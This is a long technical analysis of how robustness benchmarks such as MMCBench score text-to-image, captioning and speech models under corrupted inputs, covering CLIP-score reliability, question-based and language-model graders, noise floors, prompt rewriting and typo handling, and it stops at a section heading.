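A scorer made for long captions can be worse on short ones. *SPECS* (2025) presents such a scorer and reports a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings of short COCO captions, compared with 0.64 for ordinary CLIP. This is a problem for MMCBench, which compares older captioners that write one short sentence with newer ones that write paragraphs. The simplest solution is to ask every model for a caption of at most 40 words.

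### Tested models that share parts with the scorer

Some tested models contain a CLIP encoder or learned from CLIP's output, which could raise their scores without improving their pictures. In *GLIDE* (2021), OpenAI researchers steered an image generator with either CLIP guidance or classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but people thought classifier-free guidance produced pictures that matched the captions better. For caption matching, CLIP guidance had an Elo rating of 29.3 and classifier-free guidance had 110.9, which means classifier-free guidance would win about 62% of direct comparisons. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was exploiting flaws in the CLIP model used for evaluation.

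Generators that use CLIP have no obvious advantage in MMCBench's input-output ranking. The top generator, IF XL, encodes prompts with the language model T5 instead of CLIP, and Lafite, which learned from CLIP embeddings, comes second to last. Lafite ranks first on the output-only score, but that result is more suspect because the score compares its pictures in a CLIP space.

LLaVA and many similar captioning models process images with a CLIP-type encoder. If that encoder loses the difference between left and right, the captioner may confuse the two, and a CLIP score probably won't detect the mistake.

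One precaution is to score with a different CLIP model from the one used in training, as *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) did. Two CLIP models are still likely to share weaknesses, so a scorer of another type is safer. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends recording which scorers influenced a model's training or selection, then evaluating the model with different scorers.

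### How well CLIP scores match human ratings

Several recent studies compare CLIP scores with human ratings. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used pictures meant to represent different countries, *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) used illustrations for simplified texts, and *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025) used prompts that require knowledge of the world. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues collected judgements from three people on each of 600 generated images, many of them from prompts with a negation.

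| Material | Source | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Short COCO captions | *SPECS* | 0.64 (Pearson) |
| Short Flickr8k captions | *SPECS* | 0.53 (Pearson) |
| Pictures of different countries | *Exposing Blindspots* | 0.42 |
| Illustrations for simplified texts | *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment* | 0.17 (Pearson) |
| Prompts with and without negation | Elfatairy and colleagues | 0.13 (Kendall) |
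| World-knowledge prompts | *Align Beyond Prompts* | 0.11 (Spearman) |

Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.13 means CLIP orders about 57% of pairs the same way people do, compared with 50% for random guessing. A version of CLIP retrained on negated captions reached only 0.17.

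The COCO figure is the most relevant to MMCBench, whose captions imitate COCO's style. A benchmark also averages thousands of comparisons, which largely cancels out random errors but not a bias in favour of certain kinds of picture. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP tends to score a plain picture above a richly detailed one for the same prompt. If typing errors in a prompt make a generator leave out the background, its score could even rise.

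### Asking questions about the picture

Another approach is to break the caption into separate facts and have a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, check each one. This needs no human labels, since a language model can write the questions from the clean caption. *LogicVal* (2026) describes a version called Soft-TIFA, which records the probability the model gives each correct answer. Suppose a picture of the band gets 0.95 for the man, 0.90 for his black jacket, 0.10 for the two women and 0.90 for the blue walls. The arithmetic mean, 0.71, shows how many details are right. The geometric mean, 0.53, is lower because one low score reduces it more, which makes it a better measure of whether the picture matches the whole caption.

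Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that Soft-TIFA scores a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4% of the time with the same vision-language model.

Elfatairy and colleagues found a larger benefit from asking separate questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.48 when it judged the whole prompt at once and 0.74 when it answered separate questions. Single annotators scored 0.66 against the majority of the other two. The group's own scorer, which uses object detectors and geometric rules, reached 0.72 and also identifies which requirement failed. The group tuned its settings on 140 of the same 600 images, so the 0.72 may be slightly too high.

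All eight vision-language models agreed less with people, by 0.01 to 0.19, when asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", so questions should be in the positive form. This method is also slow. Qwen3-VL-32B took about a second per image, so the 23,000 pictures that one generator produces for MMCBench at one severity would take more than six hours.

A scorer that works well today may not work well on future models. The original GenEval benchmark checks pictures with an object detector and CLIP, and it matched human judgement on 83% of images when it came out. Kamath and colleagues later collected over 23,000 human annotations of pictures from eight generators. GenEval marked 44.8% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures correct and people marked 42.5%, but for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Image the figures were 75.4% and 93.1%. *EPIC* (2026) reports similar evidence, though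 from a model rather than people. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. MMCBench's CLIP could have a similar problem with current generators, and nobody seems to have checked.

### Sentence encoders and small changes

A sentence encoder is likely to give similar embeddings to "The train leaves at six fifteen" and "The train leaves at six fifty" because they share their subject, structure and almost all their words, even though the times differ by 35 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this weakness affected their text-to-speech results, and planned to look for a more sensitive measure. All 14 speech models had mean cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.90, which fits their suspicion but could also mean that the models really are similar.

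*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* notes that shuffling the input words harms the performance of BERT, an older language model, much less than one would expect. An encoder that depends mostly on which words are present will miss a change in who did what to whom.

A tester can cover much of this gap without a new encoder. A short program can extract the numbers, dates and names from both sentences, convert "fifteen" and "15" to the same form, and count the mismatches. The tester can then report this count next to the cosine similarity.

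### Speech recognisers as listeners

MMCBench uses the speech recogniser Wav2vec2 Base instead of the audio-text encoder CLAP, but the recogniser makes errors of its own. It ranked 36th of 40 recognisers in MMCBench's own speech-to-text results. Those results measure consistency on damaged recordings rather than accuracy on clean ones, but a tester today would be unlikely to choose this recogniser.

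If the recogniser misspells a surname the same way in both transcripts, an output-only score doesn't change. If it misspells the name in only one, the speech model loses points for the recogniser's mistake.

Testers usually check the recogniser by running recordings of people reading the same sentences through it and calculating a baseline word error rate. If the recogniser gets 8% of the words wrong in human speech, a rate of 9% for a synthetic voice is no reason to think the voice is bad.

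Subtracting the baseline can give absurd results. Rahman (2026), in *PashtoTTS-Bench*, tested synthetic voices in Pashto, a language with few speech resources. One recogniser had an error rate of 47.9% on natural speech and 24.1% on the best synthetic voice. Rahman explains that synthetic audio is acoustically cleaner, and warns against concluding that the voice is better than a native speaker. A recogniser made for Pashto had lower error rates, 34.6% and 20.4%. Both recognisers ranked the four voices in the same order, but the gaps between voices changed. On one set of sentences, the lead of one Microsoft voice over the other shrank from 8.2 points to 1.7.

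A low word error rate can also hide serious omissions. Tee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SP-MCQA*, had people listen to news passages and answer questions about the names, numbers and places in them. The synthetic voice FishSpeech had the lowest word error rate, 5.7%, compared with 8.1% for the original broadcasts. Yet its listeners answered only 81.2% of the questions correctly, the worst result of the four voices tested, compared with 92.0% for the original broadcasts. FishSpeech sometimes dropped words mid-sentence. The baseline is also imperfect, because Tee and colleagues cut some of the original recordings imprecisely.

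A newer recogniser is not always a better judge. Some recognisers can fill in numbers that testers have silenced, and might also restore words that a synthetic voice left out. It is safer to use two different types of recogniser and have people listen to the passages where the recognisers disagree.

### Language models as graders

In R-Bench, Li and colleagues had a language model grade free-form answers and captions for completeness, precision and relevance. They graded each sample five times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

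Graders agree well with people on simple questions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the automatic verdicts on generated images matched the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. But on 117 questions that required specific evidence from the picture, the grader matched people only 68.4% of the time when it answered without first locating the evidence. *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports 168 disagreements between Gemini and people on 1,200 items. More than half concerned how objects combine or relate to one another, an area where CLIP is also weak.

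Corrupted material might also mislead the grader. This risk is small in R-Bench, where the grader compares written answers and doesn't need the distorted image. It is greater if the tester shows a vision-language model the blurred photograph and asks whether a caption fits, because blur can affect the grader as much as the model it is grading. If both mistake a kitten for a dog, the wrong caption passes. The grader should therefore see only the clean photograph or caption. This doesn't help when the output is distorted, such as a generated picture full of artefacts, so people should check a sample of those outputs.

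### A procedure for testing the scorer

The first step is to score pairs whose relationship is already known. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, checking whether scorers correctly ordered series of images with more and more errors. For a caption scorer, a tester could take 100 captions and write a paraphrase of each, plus a version with one wrong number, colour, name or relation. Pairing a caption with an unrelated one gives the minimum score. The table gives invented results for two scorers.

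| Compared with the original caption | Scorer A (embeddings) | Scorer B (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| One detail changed | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated caption | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase scores above changed version | 56 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

Scorer A easily detects unrelated captions, but a wrong detail lowers its score by only 0.02, which is 3% of the gap between its scores for unrelated captions and paraphrases. For scorer B, the drop is 24% of the gap. Scorer A ordered 56 out of 100 cases correctly, which could easily be luck, since guessing would give 50 on average with a standard error of 5. Scorer A may still be useful for finding outputs that are completely wrong.

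Next, the tester compares the scorer's ratings with people's. A small study can reveal large problems. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), 12 people rated 30 images, and the automatic grader's scores correlated at 0.94 with their average ratings. The paper also reports how well the raters agreed with one another, which a tester needs to know before concluding that a disagreement is the scorer's error.

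For a consistency test, the sample should include outputs from both clean and corrupted inputs. Suppose people accept 82 of 100 outputs from clean inputs and 60 of 100 from corrupted inputs, while the scorer accepts 80 and 70. The totals are close, at 142 for people and 150 for the scorer, but the acceptance rate falls by 22 points when people judge the outputs and by only 10 when the scorer does. The scorer therefore misses more than half of the harm from corruption. If its error had been the same for both kinds of input, subtracting one rate from the other would have cancelled it out. The tester should make the same comparison for each model, because the scorer may be more lenient with some than with others.

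The last step is to replace the scorer and see whether the ranking survives. The replacement should be of a different type. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine scores for how well pictures match their prompts and found strong correlations only between variants of the same score, 0.88 for one pair and 0.61 for the two CLIP scores. Here are invented consistency scores for four models:

| Model | Scorer A | Scorer B |
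|---|---|---|
| P | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| S | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Both scorers rank P and Q above R, and R above S, but they disagree about whether P or Q is best. The rank correlation is still high, at 0.8, even though this disagreement matters most to someone choosing a model. The tester can report P and Q as tied, or show people outputs from both models for the same corrupted inputs and ask which fit the clean originals better.

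## Results for text-to-image and image-to-text models

An image generator usually produces a different picture each time it receives the same caption, so a tester has to separate the effect of a corrupted caption from random variation. Most captioning models have a setting that makes them produce the same caption every time for the same image, but a tiny change to the image can still alter the wording, and some models produce no description of a damaged image.

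### Running a text-to-image test

1. Generate several pictures from each clean caption, each with a different random seed.
2. Generate pictures from each corrupted caption with the same settings.
3. Compare all the pictures with the clean captions, which gives the input-output score and its clean baseline.
4. Compare the clean pictures with one another, then with the pictures from the corrupted captions. The second comparison is the output-only score, and the first shows how high that score could have been.

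Everything except the caption should stay the same, including the model version, image size, number of sampling steps, how strongly the prompt steers the image, and any automatic rewriting of the prompt. In MMCBench, Zhang and colleagues kept images at 256 by 256 pixels and reported the best result for any model with several checkpoints, which slightly favours models with many checkpoints.

Comparing the clean pictures with one another gives the practical maximum mentioned earlier. Suppose two pictures from the same correct caption have an average cosine similarity of 0.82, and a clean picture and one from a misspelt caption have 0.76. The misspelling accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.24 difference between 0.76 and 1. The other 0.18 is the generator's noise floor, which is present even when the caption is correct, and a tester has to measure it separately for each model.

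Using the same seed for the clean and corrupted captions removes much of this variation, but it measures only how much the corruption changes the picture for that seed. If a typing error moves the band from the left of the picture to the right, a user who ran the correct caption twice might have seen just as large a change. Comparing against the noise floor shows whether the damage goes beyond that, and it requires relatively few extra pictures. Four pictures per clean caption form six pairs, and at MMCBench's scale they add 3,000 pictures to the 24,000 that each generator already makes for one set of captions at one strength.

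Chance can still noticeably affect scores averaged over many captions. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that CLIPScore could rank the generators PixArt and Stable Diffusion 1.5 in either order depending on the random seed, even with 1,000 prompts.

### MMCBench's generators

In MMCBench's input-output ranking, IF XL was followed by its two smaller versions (638 and 619 points), Kandinsky 3 (613), Stable Diffusion v2 (601) and SDXL (589). The benchmark's 27 generators date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the tables still give a useful hint about sampling noise.

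Eight of the entries are fast versions of other generators on the list, made to draw a picture in a few steps instead of dozens. Seven of them beat the apparent original on the output-only score, and the eighth is one point behind. SDXL Turbo leads SDXL by 118 points and Stable Diffusion Turbo leads Stable Diffusion v2 by 143, but on the input-output score they trail by 2 and 37 points. The fast versions probably do well on the output-only score because they draw less varied pictures, which look more alike whatever the caption, rather than because they cope better with typing errors. Nobody can confirm this from the published tables, because they don't include repeated pictures from the clean captions.

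### TrustGen

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested eight newer generators in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, as part of the TrustGen benchmark. A language model wrote image descriptions, which the team then altered in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The table gives the average CLIP score (cosine similarity multiplied by 100) before and after the alterations.

| Generator | Clean | Altered | Change | Robustness score |
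|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | −1.37 | 92.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.44 | 32.58 | −0.86 | 94.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | −0.69 | 93.48 |
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | −0.44 | 94.77 |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | −0.27 | 94.44 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | −0.05 | 94.73 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | +0.09 | 94.34 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | +0.19 | 94.42 |

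Unlike MMCBench, TrustGen has a clean baseline, and the losses are small. Playground's is the largest, at 4% of its clean score. The last column is harder to interpret. Its formula is

$$\text{robustness}=100\left(1-\frac{|C_{\text{clean}}-C_{\text{altered}}|}{C_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

where *C* is the CLIP score. Huang and colleagues write that a higher value means greater sensitivity, but by the formula it means greater stability, and that is also how they read their results.

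Applying the formula to FLUX's two averages gives 99.8, not 94.73, so the team must have used it on each prompt and then averaged the results. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a prompt whose score rises by chance counts against the model as much as one whose score falls. FLUX's 94.73 corresponds to an average change of about 1.7 points per prompt, up or down, although its mean hardly moved.

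Chance alone could produce a change of that size. If the CLIP scores of pictures from one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two pictures differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. A σ of 1.5 points would therefore give an average difference of 1.7 points. A generator unaffected by the alterations would then score about 95, and seven of the eight models would be within two points of that. The differences between the means are more informative. With the same σ and only 100 prompts, the standard error of each change would be about 0.2, so Playground's fall would be too large to put down to chance, while the small changes for FLUX, CogView and DALL-E 3 would be indistinguishable from chance.

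### MetaLogic

A user may also phrase the same request in different ways. In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested FLUX.1 dev and DALL-E 3 on 800 pairs of prompts meant to be logically equivalent, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". They used the object detector Florence-2 to list the objects in each picture. A pair counted as misaligned if the two pictures differed in their objects, the number of objects or, for prompts that specify positions, the arrangement.

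| Rule | What changes between the prompts | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | A double negative replaces a plain statement | 52% |
| Commutative | The order of the objects | 54% |
| De Morgan | Where the negations stand | 59% |
| Associative | How the objects are grouped | 73% |
| Distributive | Whether the groups share an object | 86% |

Overall, FLUX had a misalignment rate of 59% and DALL-E 3 had 71% on prompts with the same meaning. These rates don't show how much the wording mattered. Suppose a generator gets any of these prompts right 64% of the time, regardless of wording, and its wrong pictures never match each other. Both pictures in a pair are then right in 0.64² = 41% of cases, and the other 59% are misaligned, the same rate as FLUX. A success rate of 54% would produce DALL-E 3's rate. Shen and colleagues report no run in which both pictures came from the same prompt,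 which would be needed to separate the effect of wording from ordinary unreliability.

Some prompt pairs also allow more than one correct picture. The team knew that "a cat or a dog" has this problem and rewrote its "or" prompts to avoid it. But one De Morgan template states that it is not the case that there is no cat and no dog. A picture of a cat and a picture of both animals each satisfy this, so two correct pictures can count as a misalignment. The counting templates, as printed, wrongly pair "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog". This may be only a misprint, since an example elsewhere in the paper is correct.

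The distributive and associative prompts are long and contorted, and few users would write anything like them. With ordinary "and" prompts that don't mention positions, FLUX had a misalignment rate of 21%. Adding "left" and "right" raised it to as much as 85%. The detector also makes some errors. About 90% of the flagged pairs in hand-checked samples were truly misaligned, but the team didn't report a similar check of the pairs that passed.

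### Do systems that rewrite the prompt repair typos?

*Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) shows that image generators can still fail on misspelt prompts, even after training to improve how well pictures match their captions. Part of the weakness is in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) replaced SDXL's text encoders with more robust ones, and the pictures stayed closer to the original caption after a few characters were changed. Those changes came from an attack designed to shift the embedding as far as possible, so the benefit for ordinary typos may be smaller.

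Many current systems use a language model to rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator. This should help with corrupted prompts, since a language model can easily recover "two women standing" from "two Qomen zranding". *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2.5, Nano-Banana-2.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image use a language model on every request, while Wan 3.0, Wan2.6-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro let the user turn rewriting off. On tasks where the model had to write an answer in a box, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro averaged 91.7% with rewriting on and left the box empty every time with it off.

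That experiment tested question answering, not typos. A direct test would run clean and misspelt captions, each with rewriting off and on. If misspelling lowers scores much less with rewriting on, the language model is repairing the captions. Where the system reveals its rewritten prompts, a tester can check this without generating images, by comparing the rewrites of the clean and misspelt captions. Errors that form another real word should be counted separately. For example, given "The bad, including one man in black jacket", the language model might restore "band" or take "the bad" to mean villains.

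DALL-E 3 offers weak evidence at best. It expands short prompts by default, and its CLIP score didn't fall in TrustGen. But CogView-3-Plus's score didn't fall either, and both changes are tiny. For MetaLogic, Shen and colleagues told DALL-E 3 to use each prompt as it was, so their results apply to the generator with minimal rewriting, not to the product as most people use it.

Rewriting can also do harm. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) argues that a good rewriter should never give worse results than the original prompt, but this is only a design goal. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes fluent rewrites that introduce mistakes, such as an unclear source for a flame, which become obvious only in the finished picture. If the language model words its rewrite differently each time, the variation adds to the noise floor, so the repeated clean runs must include the rewriting step.

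Text inside the picture is a special case because the user may want the misspelling. For example, a shop sign for "Kwik Fit" shouldn't become "Quick Fit". *Imag-Eval* (2026) found that generators rendered text much less accurately when the prompt contained typos, and in 30% of cases they introduced different spelling errors from the ones specified. Rewriting the prompt may not help much. *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) tried targeted rewrites on four generators and found that missing objects and actions were the easiest faults to repair and rendered text was the hardest.

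### Running an image-to-text test

As before, the model captions the clean image and then the corrupted versions, and the tester scores both sets of captions. The instruction, length limit and image size should stay fixed. Many current models accept images of any resolution, but their accuracy may depend on it. To measure this, Li, Wang and colleagues built *Res-Bench*, a test of 14,400 samples at different resolutions.

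Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next word, wherever they could. This removes random sampling but not all harmless variation. If a trace of noise makes "A group" slightly more likely than "Three people" as an opening, the rest of the caption may change too. A tester can measure this variation by captioning each clean image, then saving it again at very high quality or shifting it by one pixel, and captioning it a second time. The difference between the two captions is the noise floor for this task.

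This kind of variation may help explain why CogVLM ranks much lower on MMCBench's output-only score than on its input-output score. The table gives the mean cosines on random images under light corruption.

| Captioner | Caption compared with the image | Caption compared with the clean caption |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 0.29 | 0.83 |

CogVLM's captions fit the images slightly better, but they differ more from its own captions for the clean images, even though the corruption is light. The model may be rewording its descriptions or mentioning different true details, or it may be making different mistakes each time. Checking the individual facts in each caption would show which explanation is right.

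### What MMCBench found about captioners

Zhang and colleagues found that captioners built on large language models withstand corruption better than others. These captioners take the first 25 of 38 places on the input-output score. The best captioner without a large language model, GIT Large, has 678 points, compared with CogVLM's 857, but it still outranks seven captioners that have one. Without a baseline from uncorrupted inputs, it's impossible to tell how much of the lead comes from robustness.

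They also found that a larger language model didn't reliably help. Four captioners come in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters and otherwise similar language models:

| Captioner | Input-output: 7B, 13B | Output-only: 7B, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 816, 796 | 2205, 2225 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (Vicuna) | 788, 795 | 2179, 2207 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 779, 787 | 1946, 1976 |
| LLaVA (LLaMA 2) | 754, 769 | 2028, 2108 |

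The larger version scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the margins are tiny. LLaVA-v1.5's 7-point margin on the input-output score is a difference of about 0.002 in the mean cosine. Doubling the size of the language model generally made these captioners, all from 2023, only slightly more consistent.

A table in MMCBench's appendix shows that all 38 captioners have lower output-only scores on the hard images than on the random ones, under both light and heavy corruption. The text beside it mistakenly says that they do considerably better on the hard images, and that this confirms the selection method. The table makes more sense, because higher scores on the hard images would have counted against the method.

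### When a model declines to answer

MiniGPT-v2 ranked last on both scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images. A refusal has little to do with the image's content, so CLIP scores it much like an irrelevant caption.

The explanation may be incomplete. If damage made the model decline, heavy damage would probably lower its score much more than light damage. But on random images its input-output score falls only from 498 to 468, a smaller drop than CogVLM's. Either light damage was already enough to make it decline, or it also captioned clean images poorly. Its captions for clean images would show which explanation is right.

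Declining to describe a photograph is a failure if people can still tell what it shows, as when it is only a little blurred. If people can't tell, the model should say that it can't either, and inventing a plausible scene is worse. The earlier check with human readers shows which case applies.

A single score hides this distinction. Suppose two models each describe 100 blurred photographs:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
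|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 68 | 7 | 25 |

C gives slightly more right answers than D. But someone who can't see the photographs would get 30 false descriptions from C and only 7 from D, and could take another photograph whenever D declined. Testers should report the numbers of right answers, false descriptions and declined images, split by whether people could still read the image. They should be especially careful with the output-only score, because a model that declines every image in the same words, clean or damaged, would get a perfect score.

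### Which abilities fail first

Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on MLLM-IC, the 2025 benchmark with 40 types of corruption. It uses questions, grouped by which of 34 abilities they test, instead of captions. The results below come from a smaller version with 50 questions per ability, which cut one model's run from 75 hours to 6.3. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 11 models.

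| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 73.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.7 | 71.9 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 73.1 | 67.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 62.2 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 27.7 | 28.3 | −0.6 |

The stronger models still score higher than the weaker ones on corrupted images, but their accuracy doesn't fall by less. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, loses fewer points than GPT-4o or Gemini, and also a smaller share of its score on clean images. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rises slightly, but it is so close to chance for four-option questions that it had little room to fall.

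Blur did the most harm, lowering the average over all 11 models from 65.0 to 55.1. Compression came second, at 56.2, although it barely affected the models in VLM-RobustBench. This is probably because MLLM-IC divides the whole range of a setting such as JPEG quality into five levels, so its strongest compression is likely to be much harsher than VLM-RobustBench's.

On MLLM-IC, models given corrupted images scored lowest on average on spatial perception (53.0) and knowledge reasoning (53.6), and highest on grasping the overall scene (69.4). Without clean scores for the same abilities, we can't tell how much corruption lowered each average, and spatial questions may have been hard from the start. Qiu and colleagues do report losses for DeepSeek-VL. As blur went from its weakest to its strongest level, the model's accuracy fell more on recognising objects and their parts (by 25%) than on spatial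 perception (by 17%).

Image corruption impairs text reading the most. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) applied four families of corruption at the highest ImageNet-C severity. The table shows the results for their baseline version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Test | Main demand | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
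| ChartQA | Reading charts | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 62.9 |
| OCRBench | Reading text | 82.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 68.6 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 70.9 |
| VQAv2 | General questions about photographs | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 87.2 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 87.3 | 77.3 | 77.4 | 81.5 |

Strong blur cuts the model's accuracy by nearly three-quarters on charts but only about a ninth on school science. Reading small print requires fine detail, which blur removes first, whereas a dog is still recognisable when blurred. The questions also explain some of the difference, because guessing earns about 50% on POPE's yes-or-no questions, and a model can answer some science questions without the picture. At this severity, people may also be unable to read a few of the chart labels.

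Qiu, Kan and He (2026) propose a simpler grouping in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, based on whether a corruption damages shapes or textures. They argue that the two types of corruption cause different kinds of error, and report that correcting for both while the model answers improves robustness without retraining.

### Can mild damage improve the answers?

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes did better on degraded images. It tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B on images degraded with noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3 with clean images and higher with each of the five kinds of degradation, averaging 24.4.

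They propose that damage helps the model concentrate on what matters by hiding irrelevant detail. As evidence, they measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention over images from ScienceQA, and found that the attention generally became more concentrated as the damage grew. They also used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words. At one point in a picture of a germinating plant, it produced "plants" when the picture was noisy and unrelated words when it was clean.

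The evidence for this explanation is thin. The logit-lens result is a single example, and concentrated attention isn't necessarily better. Parikh and colleagues improved a LLaVA model and found that its attention became more spread out, which they too interpreted as a good sign. The two teams measured attention differently, but they can't both be right to treat its spread as a simple measure of quality.

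The gains are also small, and they come from weak models. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so LLaVA-1.5's gain is about 11 answers, and its accuracy is low enough for lucky guesses to matter. Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 61.6 on the clean images, did worse in 34 of 35 comparisons across all the tests and five kinds of damage, and tied in the other. As BENCH-C showed, a few lucky corrections can also hide real harm to other answers. The paradox is a good reason to count changes in both directions, but not to expect damaged images to produce better answers.

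Xing and colleagues also tried repairing the damaged images with restoration software before showing them to the models. Removing motion blur raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on TextVQA from 61.4 to 70.3, still below the 77.9 it scored on undamaged images. In other cases, restoration seemed to lower scores, but some of those figures look like software faults. Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0 on ScienceQA's image questions after every kind of restoration, though guessing would have scored above 0. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on another test in all five restored conditions.

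### Where the loss occurs

A typical image-to-text model has three stages. An image encoder turns the image into a set of features, a small connecting network (the readout) converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Damage to the image could remove information from the features, or leave it there in a form that the later stages process incorrectly.

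Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, tried to separate these possibilities. They connected one image encoder, DINOv3, to the language models of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2. They then varied two things: whether a recovery network first tried to restore the damaged features, and whether the readout had extra training to suit the features it received. These are LLaVA-1.5's scores on GQA, a set of questions about photographs:

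| Features | Original readout | Retrained readout |
|---|---|---|
| As the encoder produced them | 58.99 | 59.74 |
| After the recovery network | 58.82 | 59.67 |

Recovery didn't help, while retraining the readout helped a little. The pattern was similar across the four models and nine tests. With the original readout, recovery raised the score in only 6 of 36 cases. With recovered features, retraining the readout raised the score in 33 cases. With the retrained readout, recovered features did better than untouched ones in only 10 cases.

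This suggests that part of the loss comes from how the later stages read the features, but the evidence isn't strong. On GQA, further training on clean images alone raised the score from 58.82 to 59.35, more than half of the full gain, so much of the benefit came from extra training rather than from learning to read damaged features. The recovery network may also have failed to repair the features, since in a check on some of the GQA images it didn't bring them closer to the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues say that their design can't cleanly separate lost information from misreading.

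This setup also provides little evidence about reading text, the ability that declines most. LLaVA-1.5 scored about 10 on TextVQA here, compared with 58 for the ordinary model in Xing and colleagues' tests. The substitute encoder and readout had already lost most of the text before recovery could be tested.

Parikh and colleagues' experiment is more informative. During training, they kept the encoder fixed, corrupted the features after the readout, and taught the language model to reconstruct the clean ones. This improved Qwen2.5-VL's scores on both clean and corrupted images, so the drop between the two is the fairer comparison. Under strong noise, the drop on GQA shrank from 12.9 points to 10.9. On the reading tests it barely changed, going from 59.6 to 59.3 on ChartQA and from 50.6 to 50.5 on OCRBench. Better use of the features seems to help with questions about objects and scenes, but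 not with small text. Either the encoder discards the fine detail in a noisy image or the noise has already destroyed it. Asking people to read the same charts would show which, because if they can still read the labels, the encoder is losing information that is in the image.

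## Testing text-to-speech and speech-to-text models

When text contains a typing error, a text-to-speech model could correctly read out either the error as written or the intended word, so the tester has to choose between them before scoring. Speech recognition doesn't require this choice, because the only right answer is the words the speaker said.

### Reading a typo aloud

A text-to-speech model given the message "The trian leaves at nine" can read the typo as written, which sounds like "try-an", or correct it to "train". Someone listening to messages while driving wants to hear "train", but a blind writer who proofreads by ear needs to hear the typo to catch it.

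The choice of reference text can reverse a ranking. The voice that says "train" has a word error rate of 0% when scored against the intended sentence, while the literal voice gets one word in five wrong, or 20%. The two rates swap when the voices are scored against the text as typed.

MMCBench always compares with the clean sentence, so it rewards reading as meant. This has different effects on different parts of its list of 23 text corruptions:

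- Nobody can hear random capitals, look-alike characters or most swaps of similar-sounding words ("blew" for "blue"). A good voice should sound the same as before, so any loss is the model's fault.
- With misspellings and keyboard slips, the result depends on whether the voice repairs them.
- About nine corruptions change the wording itself, for example by deleting words, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing. Any sensible voice reads out the new wording, and it loses points for doing so.

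### MMCBench's round trip

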